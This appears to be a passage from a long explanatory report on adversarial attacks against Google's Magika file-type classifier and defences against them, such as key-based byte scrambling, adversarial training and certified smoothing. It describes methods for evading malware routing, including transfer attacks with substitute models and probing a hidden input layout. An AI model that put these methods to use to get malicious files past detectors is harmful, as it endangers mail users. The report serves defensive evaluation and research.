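| Format-preserving, 7 formats | No fixed limit | 100% |

Without format requirements, the share of files misclassified rises steeply over the first few changed bytes, then flattens as only the more resistant files remain. Changing only a handful of bytes made Magika misclassify most of the files, a weakness that its high accuracy had hidden.

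The attack's exact success rate at five bytes is less certain. The caption to the researchers' graph gives 90% at five changed bytes, but their later comparison with other attacks gives 90% at ten. Allowing more changes can't make the attack less successful, since the attacker can leave the extra bytes alone. Both figures could therefore be correct only if the success rate barely rose between five and ten bytes, which fits poorly with the statement that ten bytes are enough for nearly all files. A cautious reading is that the attack reached 90% with somewhere between five and ten changed bytes, and Magika would be easy to fool in either case.

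The 5-byte and 13-byte figures aren't directly comparable, so the increase may not come only from the need to keep the file working. The 5-byte figure covers 113 file types. The 13-byte figure covers seven, which amounts to just 70 files if Nasr and colleagues again used ten per type. For the format-preserving attack, they also first converted each file into an equivalent version with room for harmless changes. The 13 bytes seem to count only what the attack changed after that, so the finished file may differ from the original in many more places. Their abstract gives the 13-byte figure for "a malware sample" without mentioning the seven formats.

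Office documents needed the most changes, but the attack succeeded on all seven formats. The researchers expect other formats to behave similarly. That seems likely for formats that allow comments or spare data, but less certain for those with a fixed, compact structure, where an attacker can change little.

Nasr and colleagues state that the altered files kept their format and their original malicious behaviour. However, they list as a limitation that they verified malicious behaviour only for the files in their Gmail demonstration, in isolated environments, and not exhaustively across all formats. For the rest, the claim relies on how they made the changes, since altering bytes that a program ignores shouldn't affect what it does. This argument is good but imperfect, because a byte that one PDF reader skips may cause an error in another. If a tenth of the successful files had failed to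 open (an invented figure), the true success rate at 13 bytes would have been 81% instead of 90%, and the classifier would still be vulnerable even if many more had failed.

With Gmail's permission and under restricted conditions, the researchers also got one altered malicious file past Gmail's defences to their own account. Google has since addressed the weakness.

All these percentages belong to the first published model, and Google's Magika 1.0 would need its own test.

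### How much three bytes are, and how little they say about effort

Nasr and colleagues write that many of their files were several megabytes in size, so changing three bytes altered only 0.00001% of the file. That percentage is too low for files of this size. Three bytes are 0.0001% of a three-megabyte file, and 0.00001% of a file of about 30 megabytes.

More importantly, the size of the file has almost nothing to do with the attack, because only the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads can affect its label. The changes look less extraordinary when measured against what the model receives:

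| Bytes changed | Share of a 3-megabyte file | Share of Magika's 1,536-byte input |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 0.0002% | 0.33% |
| 13 | 0.0004% | 0.85% |

The researchers make the same point and add that a share between 0.1% and 1% is in line with attacks on other kinds of models. Magika is therefore about as fragile as one would expect of a neural network not trained to resist attacks.

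The number of changed bytes is also a weak measure of the attacker's effort. In research on images, changes must be small so that people don't notice them and the picture still shows the same thing. Neither reason applies to malware. A program is malicious if it does harm when it runs, however many of its bytes the attacker has rewritten. Readers of a web page don't see its HTML comments, whether the attacker changes ten characters in them or a thousand. Malware authors already rewrite their programs extensively to avoid signatures.

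A detector that fails after 50 changed bytes is hardly more difficult to fool than one that fails after 5 if the attacker has found a comment field with room for a thousand, since a computer picks the bytes in both cases. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers can make that much room in most common binary formats. The harder work is learning the format well enough to know what can change, obtaining or imitating the model, and getting the file past the other checks. Most of this work is needed only once for each format, and a program can then disguise as many files as the attacker likes.

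Nasr and colleagues keep the measure despite these objections because the small number of changes needed shows how close errors lie to the original files, and because the count allows a fair comparison between two models under the same attack. The measure works much better for ranking detectors than for deciding whether any of them is safe.

### How a weak attack produces a false pass

A detector can pass a robustness test because it is robust or because the attack was bad. Suppose the developers of the earlier toy detector, which five well-chosen changes could fool, add a last step that rounds the JavaScript score to 0 or 1. A very slight change to the input now doesn't change the rounded score, so the gradient is zero for every byte. A search that relies on gradients can no longer make a shortlist, and its success rate may fall to 0%, even though the same five changes still switch the label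 from JavaScript to plain text.

Carlini and colleagues call this gradient masking. The developers may not have intended it and may believe that their rounding step is a defence. A tester can get around it by calculating the gradients on a copy of the model without the rounding, or by trying changes to the file and looking only at the resulting labels.

According to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defences that they had tested only against fairly weak attackers, and stronger attacks then broke them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* demonstrates successful attacks on seven published defences. NIST cites two further studies, one of which bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, while the other bypassed 13 defences.

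Carlini and colleagues conclude that the tester has to design an adaptive attack, one meant to defeat the particular defence being tested. Running standard attack software with its default settings isn't enough, because its developers tuned it on older defences. A passing score on files altered to fool another model, such as lebr0nli's disguised executable, is even weaker evidence of resistance.

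To catch faulty searches, Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that the success rate reaches 100% as the budget grows. With no format requirements and a budget of all 1,536 bytes, a tester could copy in the bytes that Magika would read from a file of another type, so a success rate that levels off at 60% must come from a poor search. With format-preserving changes, even a good search may level off below 100%, because some bytes have to stay as they are. The tester should therefore run this check without the format requirements first. If a search with gradients does worse than random changes, that also suggests the search is faulty.

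Testers also shouldn't mistake a slow attack for a failed one. If finding a harmful change takes one second for one detector and ten seconds for another, and both changes are equally small, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* counts the two detectors as equally robust. A tester who stopped every search after five seconds would have passed the second detector.

### What a report on such a test needs to contain

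A buyer who reads that a detector "resisted 95% of attacks" can't tell whether the detector was strong or the search was feeble. To judge the result, they need to know:

- the exact version of the detector, including its thresholds and any cleaning of files before detection;
- what the attacker had, item by item, and whether a generic label or only a changed route counted as success;
- which files the tester used, how many there were of each type, and how many the detector got right at the start;
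- how the search worked, how long it ran, how many candidates it tried, and how the tester adapted it to the detector;
- which changes to the file counted towards the budget, including any preparation and added bytes;
- how many altered files the tester opened or ran, in which programs, and how many worked.

The results themselves should cover a range of budgets. This invented example is for 200 scripts that a detector had labelled correctly:

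| Byte budget | Scripts with a wrong label | Of these, still working | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 24 | 22 | 11% |
| 5 | 130 | 118 | 59% |
| 20 | 188 | 168 | 84% |

Counting the broken scripts would have raised the last figure to 94%. Reporting a single row would also mislead, since a vendor that quoted only the one-byte budget could truthfully advertise that 89% of scripts withstood the attack.

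Carlini and colleagues also ask evaluators to report the same model version's accuracy on unaltered inputs. Without that figure, a detector that labels almost every file "Unknown binary data" might look stable. If the search finds no harmful change to a file, evaluators should report only that this search found none within its limits.

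## Choosing a defence and counting its cost

Nasr and colleagues asked whether they could make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's malware detection. Anyone could download the model that Gmail was using, so they started by giving Gmail a private one.

Without the private model's parameters, an attacker can't calculate its gradients. They can instead use a transfer attack, in which they train a substitute model to do the same job, search for harmful byte changes on the substitute, and send the altered file to the real detector. Nasr and colleagues assumed a capable attacker who knows Magika's architecture and training code, can collect similar files, and knows how each defence works, apart from its random choices and secret values. To simulate this attacker, the researchers gathered 20 million files from VirusTotal and GitHub and trained substitutes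 on them. They tested every defence on the same 1,130 files as before.

### Retraining with another seed

The simplest defence is to retrain the same model with a different random seed. The seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the training files, so the new model has different parameters, but its accuracy is about the same. When Nasr and colleagues prepared attacks on one model retrained this way, 35% of them fooled the target with ten bytes changed, compared with 90% for an attacker who had the exact model.

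An attacker can recover most of that difference by training more substitutes and looking for changes that raise their average loss. Suppose one byte change lowers the margin for the correct label by 4 on substitute A but raises it by 1 on substitute B, while another lowers it by 2 on both. An attacker who has only A picks the first change. With both substitutes, the average reductions are 1.5 and 2, so the attacker picks the second, which is more likely to work on an unseen model. Even one extra substitute helped considerably in the experiment, and with many substitutes, the success rate approached that of an attack on the target.

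An attacker can also send several files, which makes a 35% success rate more serious. If five attempts succeeded or failed independently, at least one would get through 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). Five versions of the same file probably wouldn't be independent, so the true figure would be lower.

### Another architecture and a hidden choice of bytes

The private model can also have a different architecture from the released one. A single released model was then a poorer substitute than one with the target's own architecture. The attacker again trained several substitutes, this time varying the number and size of their layers, and tried to fool them all at once. Transfer improved, though Nasr and colleagues note that even this can't guarantee success against a defender with a lot of computing power. The attacker does have one advantage, because the substitutes needed only 95% accuracy on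 ordinary files, which would be too low for the production model.

Another option is to hide which bytes the model reads. The private model still takes 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of the file, but the starting points and length of each piece are secret. Changing a byte that the model skips has no effect, and an attack from one substitute succeeded much less often. However, training up to 4,096 substitutes with randomly shifted pieces raised the success rate above 90%.

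Training 4,096 substitutes would take one graphics card almost 80 years, or a hundred cards about 41 weeks, if each substitute took a week on one card, roughly what the original Magika needed. But an attacker can avoid much of this work by probing. They send files with the same artificial content shifted by different amounts and use the changes in the model's answers to narrow down where it starts reading. They then train substitutes only for the likely positions.

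These defences generally left accuracy on ordinary files intact, so a defender loses little by using them. They mainly raise the attacker's computing bill.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts altered files into the training set with their correct labels. Nasr and colleagues call it the most successful defence against adversarial examples. Its objective is:

Minimise over θ: E [ max of L(f_θ(x′), y) over all x′ in P(x) ]

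Here θ is the model's parameters and L is the cross-entropy loss, which ordinary training also uses. The other symbols mean the same as in the formula for worst-case error. The inner part represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted version of each file with the highest loss. The outer part represents the defender, who adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. In practice, a search approximates the maximum.

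The researchers' training loop for the private model went like this:

1. Take a small batch of ordinary files.
2. For each file, run the gradient-guided search against the public model until it has changed k bytes. In separate runs, k was 5, 10 or 15.
3. Add the altered file to the batch, with its true type as the label.
4. Adjust the private model to reduce its loss on the whole batch, then take the next batch.

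They trained for up to 100 passes through the data and kept the version with the highest average accuracy on the test set. Choosing a version by its test score may inflate that score slightly.

Step 2 departs from the objective because it searches for changes that fool the public model, which stays fixed, and trains the private model to withstand them. A search against the current private model would find its remaining weaknesses as training repaired earlier ones. Using the public model takes less computation and makes some sense against transfer attacks, but the results don't measure how well full adversarial training would work for Magika.

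The cost on ordinary files rose quickly with the number of bytes:

| Bytes changed in training | Accuracy on ordinary files | Errors per million files |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 97% | 30,000 |
| 15 | Below 90% | More than 100,000 |

Resistance improved as the number of bytes changed in training increased. But when the attacker changed more bytes than that, the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. An attacker can also train substitute models in the same way, and the researchers did not pursue this defence further.

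Losing two points of accuracy triples the number of errors and, with the test set's mix of types, adds 20,000 wrong labels per million files. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 1,000 of a million attachments carry malware, that attackers have altered 100 of these to fool the detector, and that adversarial training cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 40% (all invented figures). The detector then mislabels 50 fewer of the altered files but an extra 2% of the other 900, or 18 files, so it mislabels 32 fewer malware files overall. If attackers had altered only 20 files, the defence would prevent 10 errors on malware and add about 20. In both cases, nearly all of the 20,000 extra errors fall on harmless attachments, where they waste scanning time or block legitimate files.

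### Making the two models' gradients differ

Transfer attacks work best when two models have similar gradients, because the same byte change then harms both. Similarity unpairing, a method from earlier research, trains that similarity away. The defender starts with a copy of the private model and trains it a little further to make the public one, using this loss:

Loss = cross-entropy of the public model + λ × similarity of the two models' gradients

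Nasr and colleagues measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. λ sets how much weight this similarity gets. After ten passes through the data, the public model was about as accurate as before, and attacks prepared on it alone worked less well.

The attacker responded by applying the same procedure to the public model to produce more variants. As the number of variants grew, the attacker needed far fewer bytes to reach a 90% success rate. The defence also doesn't protect against substitute models that an attacker trains from scratch, because it changes only the model that the defender releases.

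### A secret key before the classifier

The defence that Google adopted scrambles the bytes before the private model sees them. It borrows from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes with a secret key. Magika's 1,536-byte input makes 96 such blocks. AES normally puts each block through ten or more rounds, and Nasr and colleagues use only one. A standard round treats the block as a grid of four rows and four columns:

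1. It replaces every byte with another, using a fixed table.
2. It shifts the rows sideways, which moves bytes into different columns.
3. It mixes each column, so that every new byte depends on all four old ones.
4. It combines the result with bytes derived from the key. AES also does this once before the first round.

The private model learns from files scrambled in this way with one key. An attacker who trains a substitute has to use another key, so the substitute learns different patterns.

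A fully encrypted file would be useless to the classifier, and the purpose isn't to hide the file. For example, the first 16 bytes of two PDFs might differ only in the version number, 1.4 in one and 1.7 in the other. After one standard round of AES, the difference has spread to one column, so 12 of the 16 bytes still match and the model can recognise the resemblance. After two rounds, all 16 differ. The model could then recognise only blocks it had seen in exactly that form, which probably explains why accuracy fell significantly as the researchers added rounds. Accuracy also fell when they used an AES mode that links each block to the one before. In the mode they chose, the same block always gives the same result, wherever it appears in the file.

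The classifier reportedly remained nearly as useful on ordinary files with one round of scrambling. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, while the model itself takes several milliseconds.

To test the defence, Nasr and colleagues trained 512 substitutes with different keys and seeds and looked for changes that fooled all of them. This attack had to change 50 bytes to succeed about 20% of the time. Without the defence, an attack using a single substitute succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes. In their conclusion, they report a 75% gain in robustness but don't explain what that is a percentage of, so the success rates are more useful. They also report that Gmail now uses the defence.

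### Does the open model still help an attacker?

Nasr and colleagues conclude that if the private model has a defence like theirs, an attacker with the open version "gains no advantage in crafting successful attacks". That goes further than their experiment, which measured how often attacks on substitutes with the wrong keys work on the model with the right one. To establish it, they would have to compare attackers who have the open model with equally skilled attackers who don't.

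The result also depends on which attacks the researchers tried. Against the hidden choice of bytes, attacks kept succeeding more often as the number of substitutes grew into the thousands, and here too success may keep rising beyond 512. The researchers acknowledge that attacks prepared on unrelated models might still transfer. Some of them also helped develop Magika, so a test by outsiders would be more convincing.

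Other ways of attacking the private model remain open:

- **Stealing it.** An attacker with both the key and the parameters can attack the model directly, and the researchers expect this to succeed.
- **Asking it.** The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could still get round the defence with a large search that relies only on the detector's answers.
- **Damaging the file at random.** With enough random changes, the private model makes mistakes without any substitute at all.

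Random changes may matter more than the 20% figure suggests. Fifty changed bytes can alter up to 200 of the scrambled bytes, or 13% of the model's input, because each changed byte affects a column of four. Nasr and colleagues think some of the errors at high budgets may come from this damage rather than from transfer. An attacker also has no reason to stop at 50 bytes. This doesn't contradict the claim about the open model, because someone who fills a comment with random bytes doesn't need that model. But a low transfer rate doesn't mean that a detector is hard to fool.

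It is safer to claim only that an attacker can no longer use the published parameters as a ready-made way to fool Gmail's classifier with a few bytes.

### Secret keys, secret designs and public weights

Defenders can keep a design secret, or publish the design and keep only a key secret. Carlini and colleagues advise relying on a small, replaceable secret, which favours the key. Attackers can guess an architecture, and they can probe a model to find out where it starts reading. If a secret design leaks, the defender has to invent another, which is harder than generating a new key.

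However, the comparison with ordinary encryption is weak in two ways. The private model was trained on bytes scrambled with one key, so replacing the key means retraining the model, which is far slower than changing a password. The attacker also doesn't have to find the key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, but the 512 substitutes were used to search for changes that work under many keys at once, and the search sometimes succeeded. The length of the key is therefore not a measure of the classifier's robustness.

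A related dispute is whether to release a security model's weights (its learned parameters). Opponents argue that release gives every attacker a perfect copy to practise on. Release also can't be undone once people have downloaded the weights. The experiments show roughly how much work secrecy adds: without the weights, an attacker had to train several substitute models to do nearly as well. That would deter a casual attacker, but probably not a determined one who had the published training code.

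Nasr and colleagues argue that releasing the model lets security researchers study a real system and develop better defences. Their own paper is weak evidence for this, because it lists all ten authors under Google or Google DeepMind, and they could presumably have studied the model without a public release. A better example is the user lebr0nli, who is outside the company and got the public Magika model to call a Linux executable an image. People who want to identify files on their own computers, without sending them to Google, also need the weights.

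Google currently compromises by publishing one model and running another in Gmail. The researchers have released the code for the defence, but not the training files, which are proprietary, or the attack code, which universities can request. Under this arrangement, outsiders can no longer examine the model that protects Gmail's users and have to rely on Google's own tests of it.

Organisations that download the public Magika are in a worse position, because they run the exact model that attackers have and Gmail's key doesn't protect them. To get the same protection, they would have to collect millions of files and train a model on them with their own key.

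### Defences with guarantees

All the results above come from particular attacks, and a better attack could overturn them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the label. Researchers developed the best-known method, randomised smoothing, mainly for images. It classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common label. *Position* (2025), subtitled with the warning that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the usual formula. The formula covers changes that add to or subtract from the input's numbers, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, but it does not cover inserting a byte into a file.

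*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) replaces the noise with deletion. It deletes each byte of a file with a fixed probability p, has a classifier label what is left, repeats this about a thousand times, and returns the most common label.

The guarantee is easiest to see when an attacker overwrites r bytes. The chance that a random deletion removes all r of them is pʳ. When that happens, the original and the altered file leave exactly the same bytes and get the same vote. If μ is the label's share of the vote on the original file, the attacker can reduce it by at most 1 − pʳ. The label is safe as long as

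μ − (1 − pʳ) > ½

With p at 99.5% and 128 changed bytes, pʳ is 0.526, so the label needs at least 97.4% of the vote. The researchers proved that the same limit holds when the attacker may also insert and delete bytes. Because they estimate μ from a sample of votes, the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

They tested the method on MalConv, a neural network that reads the bytes of a Windows program and decides whether it is malicious. These are some of the results on one of their two collections of programs:

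| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median number of byte edits certified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | No guarantee |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the detector correctly identified 91% of the test files and provably would still do so after any 128 edits to each file. Accuracy on ordinary files fell by about two percentage points. On the other collection, it fell much further, from 98.9% to 86.9%, with a median guarantee of 68 bytes.

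Huang and colleagues ran a commercial set of signature rules on a sample of programs and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes had triggered the rule. An attacker could probably evade most of those rules within the certified limit of 128 bytes. But in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) object that the strongest attacks on malware detectors insert thousands of bytes, far more than the limit covers.

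Their own method cuts a program into chunks, classifies each one, and takes a majority vote. An attacker who overwrites one continuous stretch of the file can affect only the chunks that stretch touches, so counting the votes gives a deterministic guarantee. With 512-byte chunks and MalConv, accuracy was 96.1% on unaltered files and provably at least 93.5% when an attacker could overwrite any one stretch of up to 10% of the file. There was no guarantee when the stretch could be 50% of the file.

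The chunk method is much weaker against scattered changes than against one continuous change. A 10,000-byte program has 20 chunks, and if all of them vote correctly, an attacker has to change 11 votes. A continuous change must cover at least 4,610 bytes to touch 11 chunks, while scattered changes can touch them with 11 bytes, one in each. Gibert and colleagues also compared their method with random deletion and found theirs much stronger against large insertions. However, they describe deleting 3% of the bytes in that comparison, while Huang and colleagues had deleted 90% or more. Unless the 3% is a slip in the description, the comparison was unfair to random deletion.

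Later work has extended these guarantees, mostly for text. *CERT-ED* (2024) adapts random deletion to texts with more than two possible labels. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of long texts than of short ones. Compared with earlier certified methods, this raised the average number of certified edits by more than 50% and lowered accuracy by at most two points, using 5,000 samples for each text. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) avoids sampling. It divides the margin by the most that a single edit can change it, as in the toy detector example. This method works only for certain networks, and its guarantees are considerably smaller, according to the *AdaptDel* paper.

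Some guarantees cover features computed from a file rather than its bytes. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) describe each program by 2,381 numbers, such as header fields and byte counts, and guarantee that the label won't change if those numbers move by less than a certain distance. In their example the distance is 0.23, which doesn't translate into any number of changed bytes. They also tested a version that reads raw bytes. With 40% of the bytes corrupted, it was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 65.5% for an unprotected model. But the corruption was random, so the test is weak evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who chooses the bytes.

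Certified detectors can also be awkward to tune. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 detectors of Windows malware and set most of them to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless files. They left the certified ones as they were, because changing the output might have invalidated the guarantee. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by building adjustable thresholds into their method. Being unable to adjust thresholds would matter for Magika, which relies on a separate one for each file type. Ponte and colleagues also found that detectors using features chosen by experts generally withstood attacks and the passage of time better than most deep networks, with or without guarantees.

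None of these publications tests a certified defence on file-type detection. The formula for random deletion covers any number of labels, so one can at least work out what it would demand of a classifier that reads only 1,536 bytes. Even if every vote agreed, it would need these deletion rates:

| Byte edits to certify | Lowest deletion rate | Bytes left to classify, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 768 |
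| 5 | 87.1% | 199 |
| 13 | 94.8% | 80 |
| 50 | 98.6% | 21 |
| 128 | 99.5% | 8 |

To withstand 13 edits, the classifier would have to recognise a file from about 80 bytes scattered over its input. Those bytes would include all five bytes of `%PDF-` less than once in two million tries. Telling JavaScript from TypeScript would be harder still. A thousand votes at Magika's usual speed would also take nearly six seconds per file, though shorter inputs and fewer votes would reduce that.

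Malware detectors can delete so much because they read up to a megabyte or more, and keeping half a per cent of a megabyte still leaves about 5,000 bytes. A file-type classifier that read whole files would also have more bytes left after deletion, but it would lose the small, fixed input that makes Magika fast.

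## Deciding where the classifier may be used

Magika's mistakes matter most where someone benefits from them. A person choosing a file-type detector should therefore first ask what happens after a file is mislabeled and who would gain from it.

### Who gains from a wrong label

| Use | Who gains from a wrong label | Measure that should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax highlighting | Almost nobody | Benign accuracy on programming languages |
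| Sorting a file collection | Usually nobody | Benign accuracy, weighted by the collection's mix of types |
| Forensic triage | Sometimes the owner of the device | Recall for the types sought, on ordinary and disguised files |
| Blocking banned attachments | Anyone sending a banned type | Attack success rate for banned types, and harmless files blocked by mistake |
| Choosing a malware scanner | Anyone sending malware | Share of malicious files that miss the right scanner, unaltered and altered |

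In a code editor, the person who writes the file is usually the one who suffers from a wrong label, so resistance to manipulation hardly matters. Google's Magika paper reports that when Google offered Magika to VS Code's developers as a replacement for Guesslang, the discussion was mainly about finer distinctions, such as C versus C++. That focus was sensible for an editor. Resistance to manipulation also matters little when sorting a collection, unless the labels also decide what people may upload.

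In forensic triage, an examiner sorts the contents of a seized disk to decide what to look at first. Recovered files have often lost their names, so a detector that needs only the contents is useful. The owner may have disguised the few files that matter, but the examiner has more time than a mail service and can run several detectors, then open the files that they label differently. A wrong label then delays the examiner, who loses evidence only if they discard files because of their labels.

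If a service blocks attachments of certain types, a sender can get a file through by making the classifier return any other label, including "Unknown binary data". If the service accepts only certain types, the sender needs one of those labels, which takes a harder, targeted attack. It may not be much harder, since Nasr and colleagues say their attack can produce arbitrary wrong labels, although they mostly counted any wrong label as a success. A list of accepted types also blocks legitimate files in rare formats.

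A detector's labels can also be put to a more sensitive use later. VirusTotal shows Magika's label to human readers, but Google wrote in its launch post that it also planned to use Magika to filter files for Code Insight, VirusTotal's tool for analysing code with generative AI. Code Insight might then skip a mislabelled PowerShell script. Anyone who approved a detector for showing labels to people should decide again before another program acts on those labels.

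### Why Google used Magika for routing

Gmail added Magika to its existing type detectors because it had higher precision and recall on many important file types, according to Nasr and colleagues. Google's launch post gives three results from production, all of them the company's own figures:

- File-type identification was 50% more accurate than with the previous system of handwritten rules.
- Google's specialised document scanners examined 11% more files.
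- The share of unidentified files fell to 3%.

Nasr and colleagues quote Google as reporting a 12% improvement in F1 score over earlier rule-based systems, instead of the 50%. Magika's lead over `file` in the benchmark is also 12 points, so this figure probably doesn't come from Gmail's traffic. The 50% is also hard to interpret, because an accuracy above 67% can't rise by half. Google may mean that errors fell by half.

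The 11% figure is the most relevant to routing because it counts files that reached a scanner. It doesn't measure how many of the extra files were malicious, or how many malicious files still went to the wrong place. If Google processes 200 billion files a week, the 3% that remain unidentified amount to 6 billion, so their treatment matters a great deal.

Google's Magika paper reports that the classifier had run in production for more than six months with no significant concerns. This is good evidence that it was fast and stable enough, but weak evidence about attacks, because nobody notices a malicious file that fools the router and gets past every other check.

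Google had a good reason to add Magika to Gmail, since more documents then reached the scanners built for them. But for the file types where Gmail came to depend on Magika, Gmail became vulnerable to the same manipulation. Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on how many malicious files attackers alter to fool the detector.

### How many altered files would reverse the choice?

Suppose a mail service receives 10,000 malicious files, and attackers have altered a share p of them to fool its detector. The service can use signature rules or a classifier, with these invented error rates:

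| Detector | Wrong on unaltered files | Wrong on altered files |
|---|---|---|
| Signature rules | 12% | 30% |
| Classifier | 1% | 90% |

If every wrong label sends the file to the wrong scanner, the numbers of misrouted files are:

Rules: 10,000 × [0.12 × (1 − p) + 0.30 × p] = 1,200 + 1,800p

Classifier: 10,000 × [0.01 × (1 − p) + 0.90 × p] = 100 + 8,900p

With no altered files, the classifier misroutes 1,100 fewer files. This difference shrinks by 7,100p, so the two misroute the same number when p is 1,100 / 7,100, or about 15.5%.

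| Share altered (p) | Misrouted by rules | Misrouted by classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,200 | 100 |
| 5% | 1,290 | 545 |
| 15% | 1,470 | 1,435 |
| 30% | 1,740 | 2,770 |

When 5% of files are altered, the classifier is a much better choice than the rules, even though it fails on nearly all the altered files. When 30% are altered, it misroutes about 1,000 more files than the rules do.

To use other rates, let a be the rules' extra error rate on unaltered files and b the classifier's extra error rate on altered ones:

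Break-even share = a / (a + b)

Here a is 0.11 and b is 0.60. The result is sensitive to both:

| Change to the invented rates | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Rules wrong on only 3% of unaltered files | 3.2% |
| Rules wrong on 80% of altered files | 52.4% |
| Classifier wrong on 3% of unaltered and 40% of altered files | 47.4% |

The second row could describe a service that receives mostly PDFs, which rules identify well. The third row matters because the 30% is the least certain of the four rates. The old antivirus study found that most disguises fooled only a minority of scanners, but an attacker who adapts to one set of rules may succeed much more often. If the rules and the classifier failed equally often on altered files, the classifier would be better at any p.

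The calculation also treats all misrouted files as equally harmful. People who take the trouble to alter a file may be sending more dangerous malware. If each altered file did three times as much damage as an unaltered one, the break-even share in the original example would fall to 5.8%.

The value of p also changes over time. An attacker has no reason to fool a classifier that nobody uses, so a measurement of p made before deployment is likely to be too low afterwards. An attacker also gains more from a file that fools a public model as more services run that model, and Google's announcement of Magika 1.0 reports more than a million downloads a month.

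### Scanning by every type that either detector names

A service can use both the rules and the classifier. If the rules label a file plain text and the classifier labels it JavaScript, the service can run the scanners for both types. A malicious file then misses the right scanner only if both detectors are wrong.

If the two detectors' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.12 × 0.01 = 0.12% of unaltered files and 0.30 × 0.90 = 27% of altered ones. But their errors may overlap more than that. In the worst case, for each kind of file, the less accurate detector is wrong on every file that the more accurate one gets wrong, so both are wrong on 1% of unaltered files and 30% of altered ones.

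| Share altered (p) | Better single detector | Both, independent errors | Both, greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 12 | 100 |
| 5% | 545 | 146 | 245 |
| 15% | 1,435 | 415 | 535 |
| 30% | 1,740 | 818 | 970 |

On the same files, using both detectors can't cause more misrouting than using either alone, and in this example it helps a lot whenever some files are altered. But the table understates the combination's errors because it keeps the rules' error rate at 30%. An attacker who knows that the service uses both detectors can keep changing a file until both are wrong. If this worked on 80% of altered files, at least 2,400 of the 3,000 altered files at p = 30% would miss the right scanner. The rules would also be wrong on at least 80% of the altered files, so using them alone would still be no better.

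The detectors' errors are probably not independent even on ordinary files, since a very short script gives every detector little information. Independence is a bad assumption under attack because the attacker can run `file` on their own machine in a few milliseconds, and one change near the start of a file may mislead both detectors, since both read those bytes.

Nasr and colleagues had to fool several detectors in their Gmail test. Gmail refused a file named `sample.exe`, and it seemed to send any file with a `.pdf` extension to the PDF scanner without relying on Magika. The researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products had missed, removed its extension, changed bytes to fool Magika, and made further changes to fool signature tools such as `file`. Gmail delivered the file, and Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, opened it in its PDF viewer despite the missing extension. On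 other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension.

That was one file, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would work. It does show that detectors don't provide independent protection, because the same person can deal with each in turn. The missing extension is also a useful warning sign, so a service could send attachments without an extension, or with one that contradicts the detected type, to every scanner it has.

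The extra scans take far more processor time than the extra detector. Running both `file` and Magika takes about 6.5 milliseconds per file at the speeds measured in the benchmark. Suppose, for illustration, that the detectors disagree on 5% of attachments and that a specialised scan of each of those takes two seconds of processor time. A service with a million attachments a week would need only about 28 more hours of processor time. With 200 billion files a week, the same policy would keep about 33,000 processor cores busy continuously. A service that large might run the specialised scan only when one of the two labels is a type that often carries malware.

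The policy suits scanning better than blocking. An unnecessary scan wastes a few seconds, but a service that blocks a file whenever either detector classifies it as an executable has the false alarms of both detectors, which mostly don't overlap.

### How often do attackers do this?

Nobody has a good estimate of p. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers mostly guess or use simple tricks, and that researchers have focused too much on attacks calculated from a model's parameters. They reason that an attacker takes the cheapest route that works, and that a defender should spend money on the most likely attacks. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks the main expense is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common mark, rather than calculating the changes.

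In the slides for a 2023 talk on this work, Apruzzese and colleagues report finding no incidents caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They also examined phishing pages on which a security company's detector had been uncertain, about 9,000 in one month, and found that most were simply unlike the training data. They answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

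The phishing study's sample would not have included files that a detector misidentified with high confidence. A successful attack can cause such errors, as when Magika identified a Linux executable as an image with a score of 1.0.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting intrusions into computer networks, repeats the argument. It cites Apruzzese's team for the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade such a detector, and adds that attackers normally lack the detector's parameters and can't easily query it. These last two reasons don't apply well to Magika, because anyone can download the public model, and anyone with two Gmail accounts can send a file from one to the other and see whether it arrives.

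Nasr and colleagues reply that file-type detection is a realistic case where an attacker should prefer adversarial examples to other methods, because the router is the easier target. They used Mitra, a public tool that already does part of the engineering by finding bytes an attacker can safely change in 40 file formats.

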